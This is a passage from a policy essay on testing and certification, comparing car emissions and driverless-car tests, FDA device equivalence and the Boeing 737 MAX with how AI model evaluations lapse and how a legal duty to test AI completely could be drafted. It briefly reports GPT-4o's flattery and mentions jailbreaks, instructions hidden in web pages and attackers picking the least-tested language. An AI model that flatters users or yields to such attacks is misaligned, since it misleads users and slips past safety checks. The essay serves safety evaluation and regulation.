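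The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road since 2015. Most of the diesels approved before the change emitted far more than their limits of 80 or 180 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their road limit. If those 90 were a random sample, up to about 3.3 per cent of such cars could still fail, by the same calculation used for AI tests that find no failures. The centre chose the cars by technology, sales and manufacturer rather than at random, so this figure is only a guide.

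Roadside measurements also show that average NOx emissions from new diesel cars had fallen close to the level of petrol cars by September 2025, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025). The instruments measure the exhaust of passing cars, which makes it much harder for software to recognise a test. The road test probably caused much of the fall, although the new laboratory test and stronger enforcement arrived at about the same time.

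A road test is still a criterion fixed in advance, with permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer could design a car that pollutes heavily outside those ranges. But the change to road testing removed the single sequence of speeds that a car could be programmed to recognise. Regulators also check cars already in use, so a car that passed before sale can still fail later.

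### How far a driverless car would have to drive

A short road test works for exhaust because a car produces exhaust whenever its engine runs. But fatal crashes are so rare that a driverless car could drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate a rate at least that low.

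With no deaths, they would need to drive 275 million miles for 95 per cent confidence. That distance is three divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, the same standard would require about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If they caused 20 per cent fewer deaths, testers would need to drive them about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it at 95 per cent confidence. For an 80 per cent chance, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If the improvement were only 5 per cent, they would need 215 billion miles.

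The distances are much shorter for more common events. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars match it. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about minor crashes before release, but very little about deaths. *Driving to safety*, a journal version of the paper, adds that developers will probably change the cars during a years-long test, so the test may need even more miles.

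Kalra and Paddock assume that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A researcher who reworked their calculation objects, in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would build such a car without many precautions. A more realistic question is how far driving raises the confidence that those precautions already justify. Strong safety claims are still hard to prove this way, and the answer depends heavily on how much confidence the developer can defend before any driving.

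A fleet of 10,000 cars instead of 100 would drive the first 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But a company with that many cars on public roads has in effect already released them, so this evidence comes too late for the original release decision and can only support a decision to continue.

### The United Nations rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for international rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also run a safety management system, which auditors can examine to see how the company finds and corrects hazards. Manufacturers must combine this evidence in a safety case showing that the automated driving system can handle the whole task of driving safely.

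Each kind of evidence makes up for some weakness in another. Simulation can repeat a rare event thousands of times, such as a child running out from behind a bus, but the results depend on how accurately the child and bus are simulated. Track tests use a real car, though in far fewer situations. Road tests include situations that no engineer planned, but hardly any rare ones. Manufacturers therefore have to keep monitoring the cars after release and report what happens. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* notes that the rules also cover data recording, which can help investigators work out what a car did before a crash.

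The combination still leaves room for judgement. A safety case can overlook a hazard, and an auditor who finds that a company is well run has not shown that its cars are safe. The FIA, the world motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Officials have also had to revisit older vehicle rules to fit automated driving. By June 2026 they had proposed 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

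The regulation under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals was not yet in force in late 2026, although headlines in June announced that the UN had adopted the rules. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It becomes binding six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. Even then, a country that objects or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation does not have to accept vehicles approved under it.

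## Reusing earlier evidence for a changed product

Most new aircraft, cars and AI models are updates of earlier ones, and their makers rarely repeat every test. The maker picks a reference product that has already passed an assessment and lists how the new product differs from it. It then argues that most differences don't matter and runs new tests only for the rest. Chemical companies that use read-across make this kind of argument, and so did Anthropic when it compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1.

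Suppose the calculator maker releases a version with a brighter display. The arithmetic chip is the same, so the engineer keeps the old multiplication results and checks only that the display shows every digit. But the brighter display draws more current, so less voltage reaches the chip when the battery is weak, and the calculator starts to make multiplication errors. The old results no longer apply, even though the chip is unchanged and the list of differences was complete.

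### The European rule for similar models

In Appendix 2 of the European code of practice, Samwald and colleagues set conditions for relying on an earlier AI model. These conditions apply to each systemic risk separately, so a new model can count as similar to an old one for biological weapons but not for hacking.

The provider first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment and had its Model Report reach the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The provider's own models meet this condition automatically, as does another company's model if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks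 are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- After carrying out the code's search for risks, the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
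- The provider knows of no difference, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The benchmark condition would be almost impossible to meet without some allowance for error. If two models are equally capable and the provider runs ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new model scores higher on none of them is only about one in 1,000. But small benchmarks can't show that a difference is negligible. If both models get about 60 per cent of 500 questions right, chance alone can easily produce a gap of six percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 18,000 questions, or fewer if the two models tend to miss the same ones. The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors.

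Similar status can exempt the provider from outside evaluation, from sending the AI Office an updated report every six months, and from publishing a summary of the report. The provider still has to do its own assessment of the model, so it mainly loses the outside check on its judgement.

### Whether small steps can add up

A provider could compare each new model with the one before it. In the invented hacking example, the agent solved 12 of 100 challenges and the danger threshold was 40. If each new model solved two more challenges than the last and the provider called every increase minor, the fourteenth update would reach the threshold without an outside evaluation at any step.

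The code doesn't state explicitly whether a similarly safe model can become the next reference. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. A provider could argue that B did so, because the exemptions are part of the procedure. However, if A loses its status as a reference, the provider has six months to find another one for B or complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's assessment. This wording implies that B had not completed the full assessment, so C would have to be compared with A. The fourth increase of two challenges would then count as an increase of eight, which is much harder to call minor.

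Other parts of the code also make drift harder. A provider that knows the hacking score has risen from 12 to 30 has reasonable grounds to doubt the comparison, even if the last step was small. It must also update its report whenever something materially undermines the original justification for release, which keeps the original evidence relevant. But the exemption from six-monthly updates removes a regular chance to notice the change. The code discourages drift but does not clearly prevent it. The AI Office could do so by accepting as references only models that had completed every part of the assessment.

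Another gap is that models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having passed the code's assessment. This matters little for the most capable new models, which would score well above these older ones, but it could help a provider with a smaller model.

### Hip implants and substantial equivalence

American law on medical devices has a similar gap. Before 1976, the FDA generally did not review devices before sale. A law passed that year let a company sell a new device of moderate risk if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This procedure is known as 510(k), after a section of the law. A device cleared this way could itself serve as a predicate, which led to long chains of devices, each cleared by comparison with an earlier one.

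The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) defines when a new device counts as equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety. Since 1990, the predicate can be a device that came after 1976, so a company can claim equivalence to a device that the FDA cleared as equivalent to another. Many of these chains start with a device from before 1976 whose safety nobody had individually evaluated.

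About a third of devices entering the American market used this procedure, while 67 per cent needed no review beforehand and 1 per cent went through full approval. According to the Institute of Medicine, about 15 per cent of the submissions the FDA decided on from 2005 to 2007 were for devices with new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5 per cent of those devices equivalent. That rate alone doesn't prove the FDA was too lenient, since companies may have submitted only devices they expected to pass.

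Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, show what can go wrong. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such implant back through 95 devices. The Gray Sheet's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* identifies the implant as DePuy's ASR. About 93,000 patients worldwide received an ASR between its introduction in July 2003 and its recall in August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

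*Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* gives Australian figures showing that surgeons had to operate again within five years on 10.9 per cent of hips with the resurfacing version of the ASR, compared with 4 per cent of hips with other resurfacing implants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, a trial would have needed to follow about 230 patients with each type of implant for five years.

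According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the Australian joint registry, which records such operations, reported the high rate in 2007. The FDA still cleared larger sizes of the ASR's total-replacement version in July 2008, with balls 57 to 63 millimetres across. Innolitics, which summarises FDA files, reports that DePuy provided no clinical data and relied on similarities in design and material.

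Medical Xpress (2012) describes a study of 31,171 metal-on-metal total hip replacements in England and Wales, 6.2 per cent of which needed another operation within five years. Each extra millimetre of ball size raised the risk of failure by about 2 per cent. If that trend is constant, ten extra millimetres raise the risk by about 22 per cent, although a comparison between neighbouring sizes would show almost no difference.

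The Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real test of safety while it required only equivalence to an earlier device, and recommended replacing it. The Institute did not claim that most cleared devices were unsafe, and saw no public-health crisis. Long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them, but the data on how devices performed after sale were too poor to support firm conclusions. The recommendation led to a sharp exchange with manufacturers, according to Cardiovascular Business' *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*.

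### Change plans agreed in advance

This system is a particular problem for software makers, who may want to change a device every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company agree on future changes with the FDA in a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes, how the company will test them and how they could affect safety. The company can then make those changes without a new submission.

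Suppose a program finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a test set that the company never uses for training. A version that also looks for tumours would be outside the plan and need a new submission.

Section 515C also limits drift. A company that wants to show that a new device is equivalent to an older one must use the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved as the predicate, not one changed under a plan. A plan works best for changes that the company can foresee, and it guards only against problems that its tests cover. If the 92 per cent requirement covers only adults, a later version could get worse at finding strokes in children and still pass.

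### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also build on earlier approvals. Under the American changed-product rule, a company that modifies an approved aircraft must generally show that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet current safety requirements. Unaffected parts can stay under older requirements. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, some of the requirements it applied dated from the first 737 in 1967.

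The MAX had new engines and a new software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds after finding in flight tests that the aircraft handled unacceptably when close to a stall. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis gave a limit of 0.6 degrees for each movement of the stabiliser, but the final version of MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees.

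Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to DW. Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had caused the flight control software, MCAS, to push the nose down. The FAA then asked experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA to examine how it had approved the flight controls. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) contains their findings.

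The experts found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The rule had worked for separate changes but had not dealt adequately with their combined effects. The sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was the same as on the previous 737. None of the changes affected it, so it did not count as an affected area, even though MCAS depended on its readings. The experts therefore recommended that companies also examine the areas *affecting* a change. For the calculator, this would mean examining how the battery affects the new display as well as how the display affects the battery.

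Boeing did not update its certification plans and some of its safety documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Many documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups received the information in pieces. The experts believed that the FAA's engineers would probably have demanded a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if they had known all the details. The experts made this judgement after two crashes, but it fits the other evidence of poor communication.

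Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking in enough detail that they still applied. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a fault, but the experts found no studies to support the official guidance behind this assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so pilots who responded within four seconds would have had to correct a movement of only about 1.1 degrees. Another test used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second, although MCAS moved the stabiliser about a third faster.

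The experts wanted a company to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the company shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to reuse old evidence. They did not propose repeating every test after every change. The depth of the assessment would depend on how much the change matters.

### When old AI results lapse

Showing that a change does not affect the rest of the product is even harder for an AI developer than for Boeing, because further training alters the weights that the model uses for every subject. Each of the changes that led to GPT-4o's flattery had looked beneficial on its own.

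The European code lists further training, additional tools and more computing time per answer as examples of changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. If a change is deliberate and materially undermines the original justification, the provider must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change, but doesn't have to repeat the parts that are still appropriate. The table suggests which results to repeat.

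| Change | Results that usually lapse | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Refusals, jailbreak resistance and other behaviour; failures at tasks the training could help with | Failures at tasks far beyond the model's ability, after a quick check |
| New tools | Failures at tasks the tools could help with; tests of the model as an agent | Results for use without the tools |
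| Safeguards removed | Every result that depended on those safeguards | Ability tests run without them |
| More computing time per answer | Failures at tasks near the limit of the model's ability; refusal rates | Results from tests with at least as much computing time |

Evidence that a model can do something dangerous usually holds up better after an update than evidence that it can't. If the model completed a cyberattack with little computing time, it can almost certainly do so with more, but a model that failed under the old limit may succeed under a higher one. Developers can keep negative results valid for longer by testing with more computing time than users will get. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of developers adapting computing time in tests, including flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and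 "pass@5" scores in weapons tests. A pass@5 score counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

Results can also become invalid even if the model hasn't changed, for instance if researchers find that an old benchmark doesn't measure what they thought it did. The code treats such developments as grounds for updating the report.

### One update worked through

Suppose a developer gives its model a web browser and four times as much computing time per task, but doesn't change the weights or safeguards. The old suite included the hacking test in which the agent solved 12 of 100 challenges, a biology test without internet access, 1,500 unsuccessful jailbreak attempts in a chat window, and a test for hate speech.

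The earlier hacking result no longer applies because the changed product uses more computing time. If the agent always solves the same 12 challenges and has no chance at the others, four attempts at each will still produce 12 successes. If it has a 12 per cent chance at every challenge, four independent attempts at each will solve about 40 on average (1 − 0.88<sup>4</sup> is 40 per cent), which is the danger threshold. The old score fits both cases, and longer reasoning could help even more than repeated attempts, so the developer has to run the test again.

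The biology test result no longer holds if the model failed because it lacked facts that it can now look up with the browser. The hate speech results still hold for customers who use the model without the browser and with the old amount of computing time, because nothing has changed for them. Those results would no longer hold if the update also included further training, even on harmless data such as customer-service conversations.

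The 1,500 clean jailbreak trials put an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the harm rate, but only for the old settings. A further 300 clean trials under the new settings would support only a looser bound of 1 per cent. To keep claiming 0.2 per cent, the developer has to argue that the extra computing time does not affect refusals. It also needs a new test for instructions hidden in web pages, since the old model could not open web pages.

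Suppose the agent now solves 21 hacking challenges. This developer requires stronger safeguards once the agent solves 25, so it releases the update. Six months later it increases the computing time again, and the agent solves 24. That is only three more than the previous version solved, but twice as many as the agent solved in the original assessment.

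## How a duty to test completely could be written

A law can't simply order developers to "test completely", because nobody can try every prompt. Its drafters have to define a complete set of tests or decide who will. They can choose among five basic forms of duty, or combine them.

### Five forms of the duty

| Form of duty | What an inspector can check | What it leaves out | How a developer can game it |
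|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tests | Whether the developer ran each test | Dangers that aren't on the list | Train the model on the listed tests |
| Quota per risk | Whether each risk has enough questions | Whether the questions are hard and varied enough | Write many easy or nearly identical questions |
| Tests derived from risk scenarios | Whether each scenario has a test | Scenarios nobody thought of | Write only scenarios that the model will pass |
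| Claim that the evidence must support | Whether the results justify the claim | Dangers outside the claim | Word the claim narrowly |
| Duty to state and justify every gap | Whether each gap has a reason and a response | Gaps the developer didn't notice | Give the same vague reason for every gap |

If a fixed list of tests for calculators included 37 × 43, a dishonest maker could build a calculator that gets that problem right and many others wrong. Under a scenario duty, the engineer would start from a situation such as a pharmacist working out a dose, and so would test decimals. Under a claim duty, the maker could choose a useful claim that is hard to support, such as "multiplies any two eight-digit numbers correctly", or an easy but nearly useless one, such as "adds single digits correctly".

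The main objection to lists and quotas is that developers may teach to the test. One answer is to keep the questions secret. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with models that handle both images and text. Kaur likewise wants independent bodies to hold test sets under controlled access. But outsiders can't judge secret questions, so someone independent of both the developer and the question writers has to check that the questions are good.

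A duty based on claims is harder to satisfy by rote. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case" with three duties: to support the claim, to rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and to let others challenge and correct it. The developer would supply evidence about the model's abilities and limits, and a company using the model would show that this evidence applies to its own users. The assessor would decide how much evidence to require based on how severe an error would be and whether it could be reversed. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions, which is much less likely when they are counting test questions.

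### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and give reasons for each. Outside experts would review these reasons. Developers would have to stop development and certain deployments if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the reasons were inadequate.

For an existing model, the assumptions are three premises of the inability argument: a complete list of threats, valid proxy tasks and full elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more for deciding whether the next model is safe to build. A developer usually relies on a precursor, a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and must assume it will appear early enough to serve as a warning. If the dangerous ability appears at 1.5 times the training computation at which the precursor appears, a developer that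 tests each time computation doubles would have about a 42 per cent chance of running no test between the two points.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people, with help from experts. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no person would consider. They want work on high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with "very high probability". Applied strictly, this rule could improve safety reports but also halt much advanced AI development. Legislators could keep the declarations and drop the halt, but an unjustified assumption would then have few consequences. As a compromise, they could let a developer proceed only if it acts as though the doubtful assumption were false.

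Anthropic's *Risk Report* and the European code already contain parts of such a declaration. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must address and grades how far a company may waive each one. An AI law could make the duty to test less rigid in the same way. It could forbid any waiver for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and allow companies to waive tests for less serious risks if they give reasons.

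### What the developer would have to report

A declared gap is of little use if readers can't tell how the developer ran the other tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report must state, for example, the exact version of the model, the number of questions and whether anyone compared the automatic scoring with human scoring. It earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

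STREAM also requires the developer to state which score would rule out a dangerous ability, and whether it chose that score before testing. In an invented example, science students without specialist training score 60 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, while a higher score calls for further tests.

STREAM replaces vague questions with specific ones to try to prevent empty compliance. For example, one of the questions that replaced "Does it describe how the test was developed?" is whether someone independent reviewed the answer key.

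*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation or a description of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports predate STREAM, so the scores show how much developers left out before it existed, not whether it changes what they do.

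One omission hid a model's improvement over its predecessor. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version that requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier version had reached its ceiling. A test can therefore stop distinguishing between models well before any model scores 100 per cent.

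STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer can get full marks by describing a bad test candidly. Kaur's template comes closer to judging the evidence. It has 22 fields for each category of harm, including what counts as one trial, how strongly related the prompts are and which claim the result supports.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents explained how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur argues that developers already hold most of the data for the template. They plausibly have the counts of trials and failures, but the template also requires the rates at which the testing procedure flags dangerous models and acceptable ones. Measuring these rates takes extra experiments, and Kaur concedes that the rate for acceptable models is hard to estimate.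 A law could require the counts immediately and let developers declare the missing rates as gaps.

The counts also mean little unless readers know whether safeguards were on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for results from both settings. A model that has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it may be acceptable as a restricted online service, but not with its weights published. If a model lacks the ability but doesn't refuse reliably, the developer may be able to release it but needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model.

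In Bowen and colleagues' survey of company reports, OpenAI's report on o1 gave results for dangerous abilities both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave them only with safeguards on, and Anthropic's reports gave them only with refusals reduced. Meta had tested a model "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. A law would therefore have to define "without safeguards". Bowen and colleagues propose defining it as a version of the model that refuses nothing. A developer could demonstrate this by reporting that version's refusal rate.

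Some of this information could help an attacker. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's confirmation. Lists of gaps need the same care, because an attacker who reads that safeguards have not been tested in Swahili could start there. The developer could give the authority the full list and, until it has closed the gaps, publish only their number and seriousness.

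### Technical guidance and audits

A law can leave the details of testing to technical guidance, which officials can update more quickly. In January 2026 NIST published a draft of such guidance, AI 800-2, for automatically scored tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has already built on the draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to state what a test leaves out, to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample, and to check whether the test still distinguishes between the strongest models. It doesn't cover safeguards, agents, propensities, human uplift trials or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could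 follow all of it and still leave most of a coverage table empty.

Guidance that names particular tests can go out of date within months. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped distinguishing between the leading models. This was true of 54.5 per cent of the benchmarks more than five years old, but also of 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old, so replacing old tests with newer ones won't solve the problem. A law can describe what a test must be able to show, and leave a technical body to name tests that currently meet that requirement.

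Developers can also build tests for the purpose. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, with a four-stage method for building them. The method suits a duty based on scenarios, but it gives developers more room to choose tests their models will pass.

Someone then has to check what the developer did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest.

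Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for advanced models in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third and fourth infeasible for now. Lawmakers therefore can't yet rely on an audit to prove that a company has hidden no failed tests, which is a reason to punish hiding them severely. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a formality, and propose a body to audit the auditors.

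### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration. It doesn't come from any law or proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

1. Scope. This clause applies to every model that could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, unless the developer has shown that the model lacks that ability. It applies separately to an online service and to published weights. Before testing, the developer writes down the claims that its tests have to support.
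2. Required cells. The authority publishes a table of risks, kinds of test and conditions of use, and marks the cells that no developer may leave empty. The developer adds the risks that its own scenarios reveal. It also adds every language in which the model answers at least half as many questions correctly as it does in English.
3. Minimum evidence. For each cell, the developer reports the number of independent trials, the number of failures and which safeguards were on. The results must support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. A test can't support a claim that a model lacks an ability, or has no more of it than another model, if it is too easy to reveal the difference.
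4. Declared gaps. If the evidence for a cell is missing or too weak, the developer explains why and describes the worst result that an adequate test could plausibly have given. It then adds the protection that this result would require, and completes the test within 60 days.
5. Independent check. Before release, an assessor chosen by the authority confirms that every cell has a result or a declared gap, and then judges whether each is adequate. The assessor also repeats two tests, picked at random, with questions that the developer hasn't seen.
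6. Expiry. A result lapses when a change to the model, its tools or its safeguards could alter it, and after six months in any case.
7. Consequence of omission. If a cell has neither a result nor a declared gap, the developer may not release the model, and the authority may fine a developer that does. If the assessor rejects a declared gap, the developer may not offer the affected use until it has corrected the problem, but it pays no fine. The highest fines apply to developers that knowingly hide a gap or a failed test.

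Under these penalties, a developer loses less by admitting a gap than by hiding it. The rule on languages stops a developer from leaving Swahili out of the table by declaring it "unsupported" when the model answers Swahili questions well.

### The clause applied to one release

Suppose a developer wants to offer online a model that answers well in English, Hindi and Swahili. The developer makes three claims: that the model would solve fewer than a quarter of hacking challenges like those in its test, that it is no better at biology than its predecessor, and that at most one in 1,000 requests for help with an attack gets a harmful answer. For each of the two risks, the table requires one test of ability and three tests of safeguards, one in each language, for a total of 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 cells. The authority has marked only the two English safeguard cells as ones that no developer may leave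 empty.

| Cells | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability (1 cell) | 12 of 100 challenges solved | Accepted; the upper bound is about 19% |
| Biological ability (1 cell) | 97 of 100 questions correct, the same as the predecessor | Gap, because the test is at its ceiling |
| Safeguards in English and Hindi (4 cells) | No failures in 3,000 independent trials per cell | Accepted; the upper bound is just under 0.1% |
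| Safeguards in Swahili (2 cells) | None | Gap |

Software that checked only for empty cells would accept the biology score. The assessor has to notice that a much more capable model could have gained at most three points, so equal scores are weak evidence that the new model is no better. The developer must either run a harder test before release or assume that the model has reached the next level of biological ability and add the safeguards for that level.

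The developer argues that the Swahili gap doesn't matter because few of its customers write in Swahili. The assessor rejects this because an attacker can choose whichever language has the weakest safeguards. The two gaps also make each other worse. The developer relies on stronger safeguards to make up for the biology gap, but nobody knows whether those safeguards work in Swahili. An assessor who considered each gap separately could miss this.

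The developer therefore blocks requests in Swahili until it has tested its safeguards in that language. It also has to test the block, including with requests that mix languages, but this is easier than testing the safeguards because the tester only has to check whether the model answered and doesn't need an expert to judge how dangerous the answer was. Swahili speakers lose the service even for harmless questions, which is why the clause has a deadline.

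If the developer had faked one of the eight results, the authority would have only a 25 per cent chance of choosing that test when it repeated two at random. Repeating six would raise the chance to 75 per cent but cost three times as much.

Cost becomes a more serious objection when a model supports many languages. With 50 languages, two risks and 3,000 trials per cell, the safeguard tests alone would take 300,000 trials, and people would also have to check the automatic scoring in every language. The authority could require full tests in the five most used languages and, for each risk, another 3,000 trials spread over the other 45, for a total of 36,000. Each of the less used languages would get about 67 trials per risk, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is about 4.4 per cent. Testing for rarer failures in those languages would remain a declared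 gap.

Even 36,000 trials may be too many for a small company. The clause therefore exempts models that lack the dangerous abilities, which a short, easy test can often show for a weak model. Exempting companies with low revenue would be simple, but a small company can also release a dangerous model, for instance by further training one that it downloaded. The authority could also pay for test sets that several developers share. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice, so letting small developers use them could weaken the evidence.

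A full table covers only known risks, and Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on these can create unwarranted confidence. The authority could require developers to spend a fixed share of their testing time on open-ended searches for new dangers, and forbid them to advertise a model as "completely tested". In the example, the developer would instead publish its three claims and report that it had enough evidence for five of the eight cells, that it blocks Swahili, and that it assumes the model is better at biology than its test could show.
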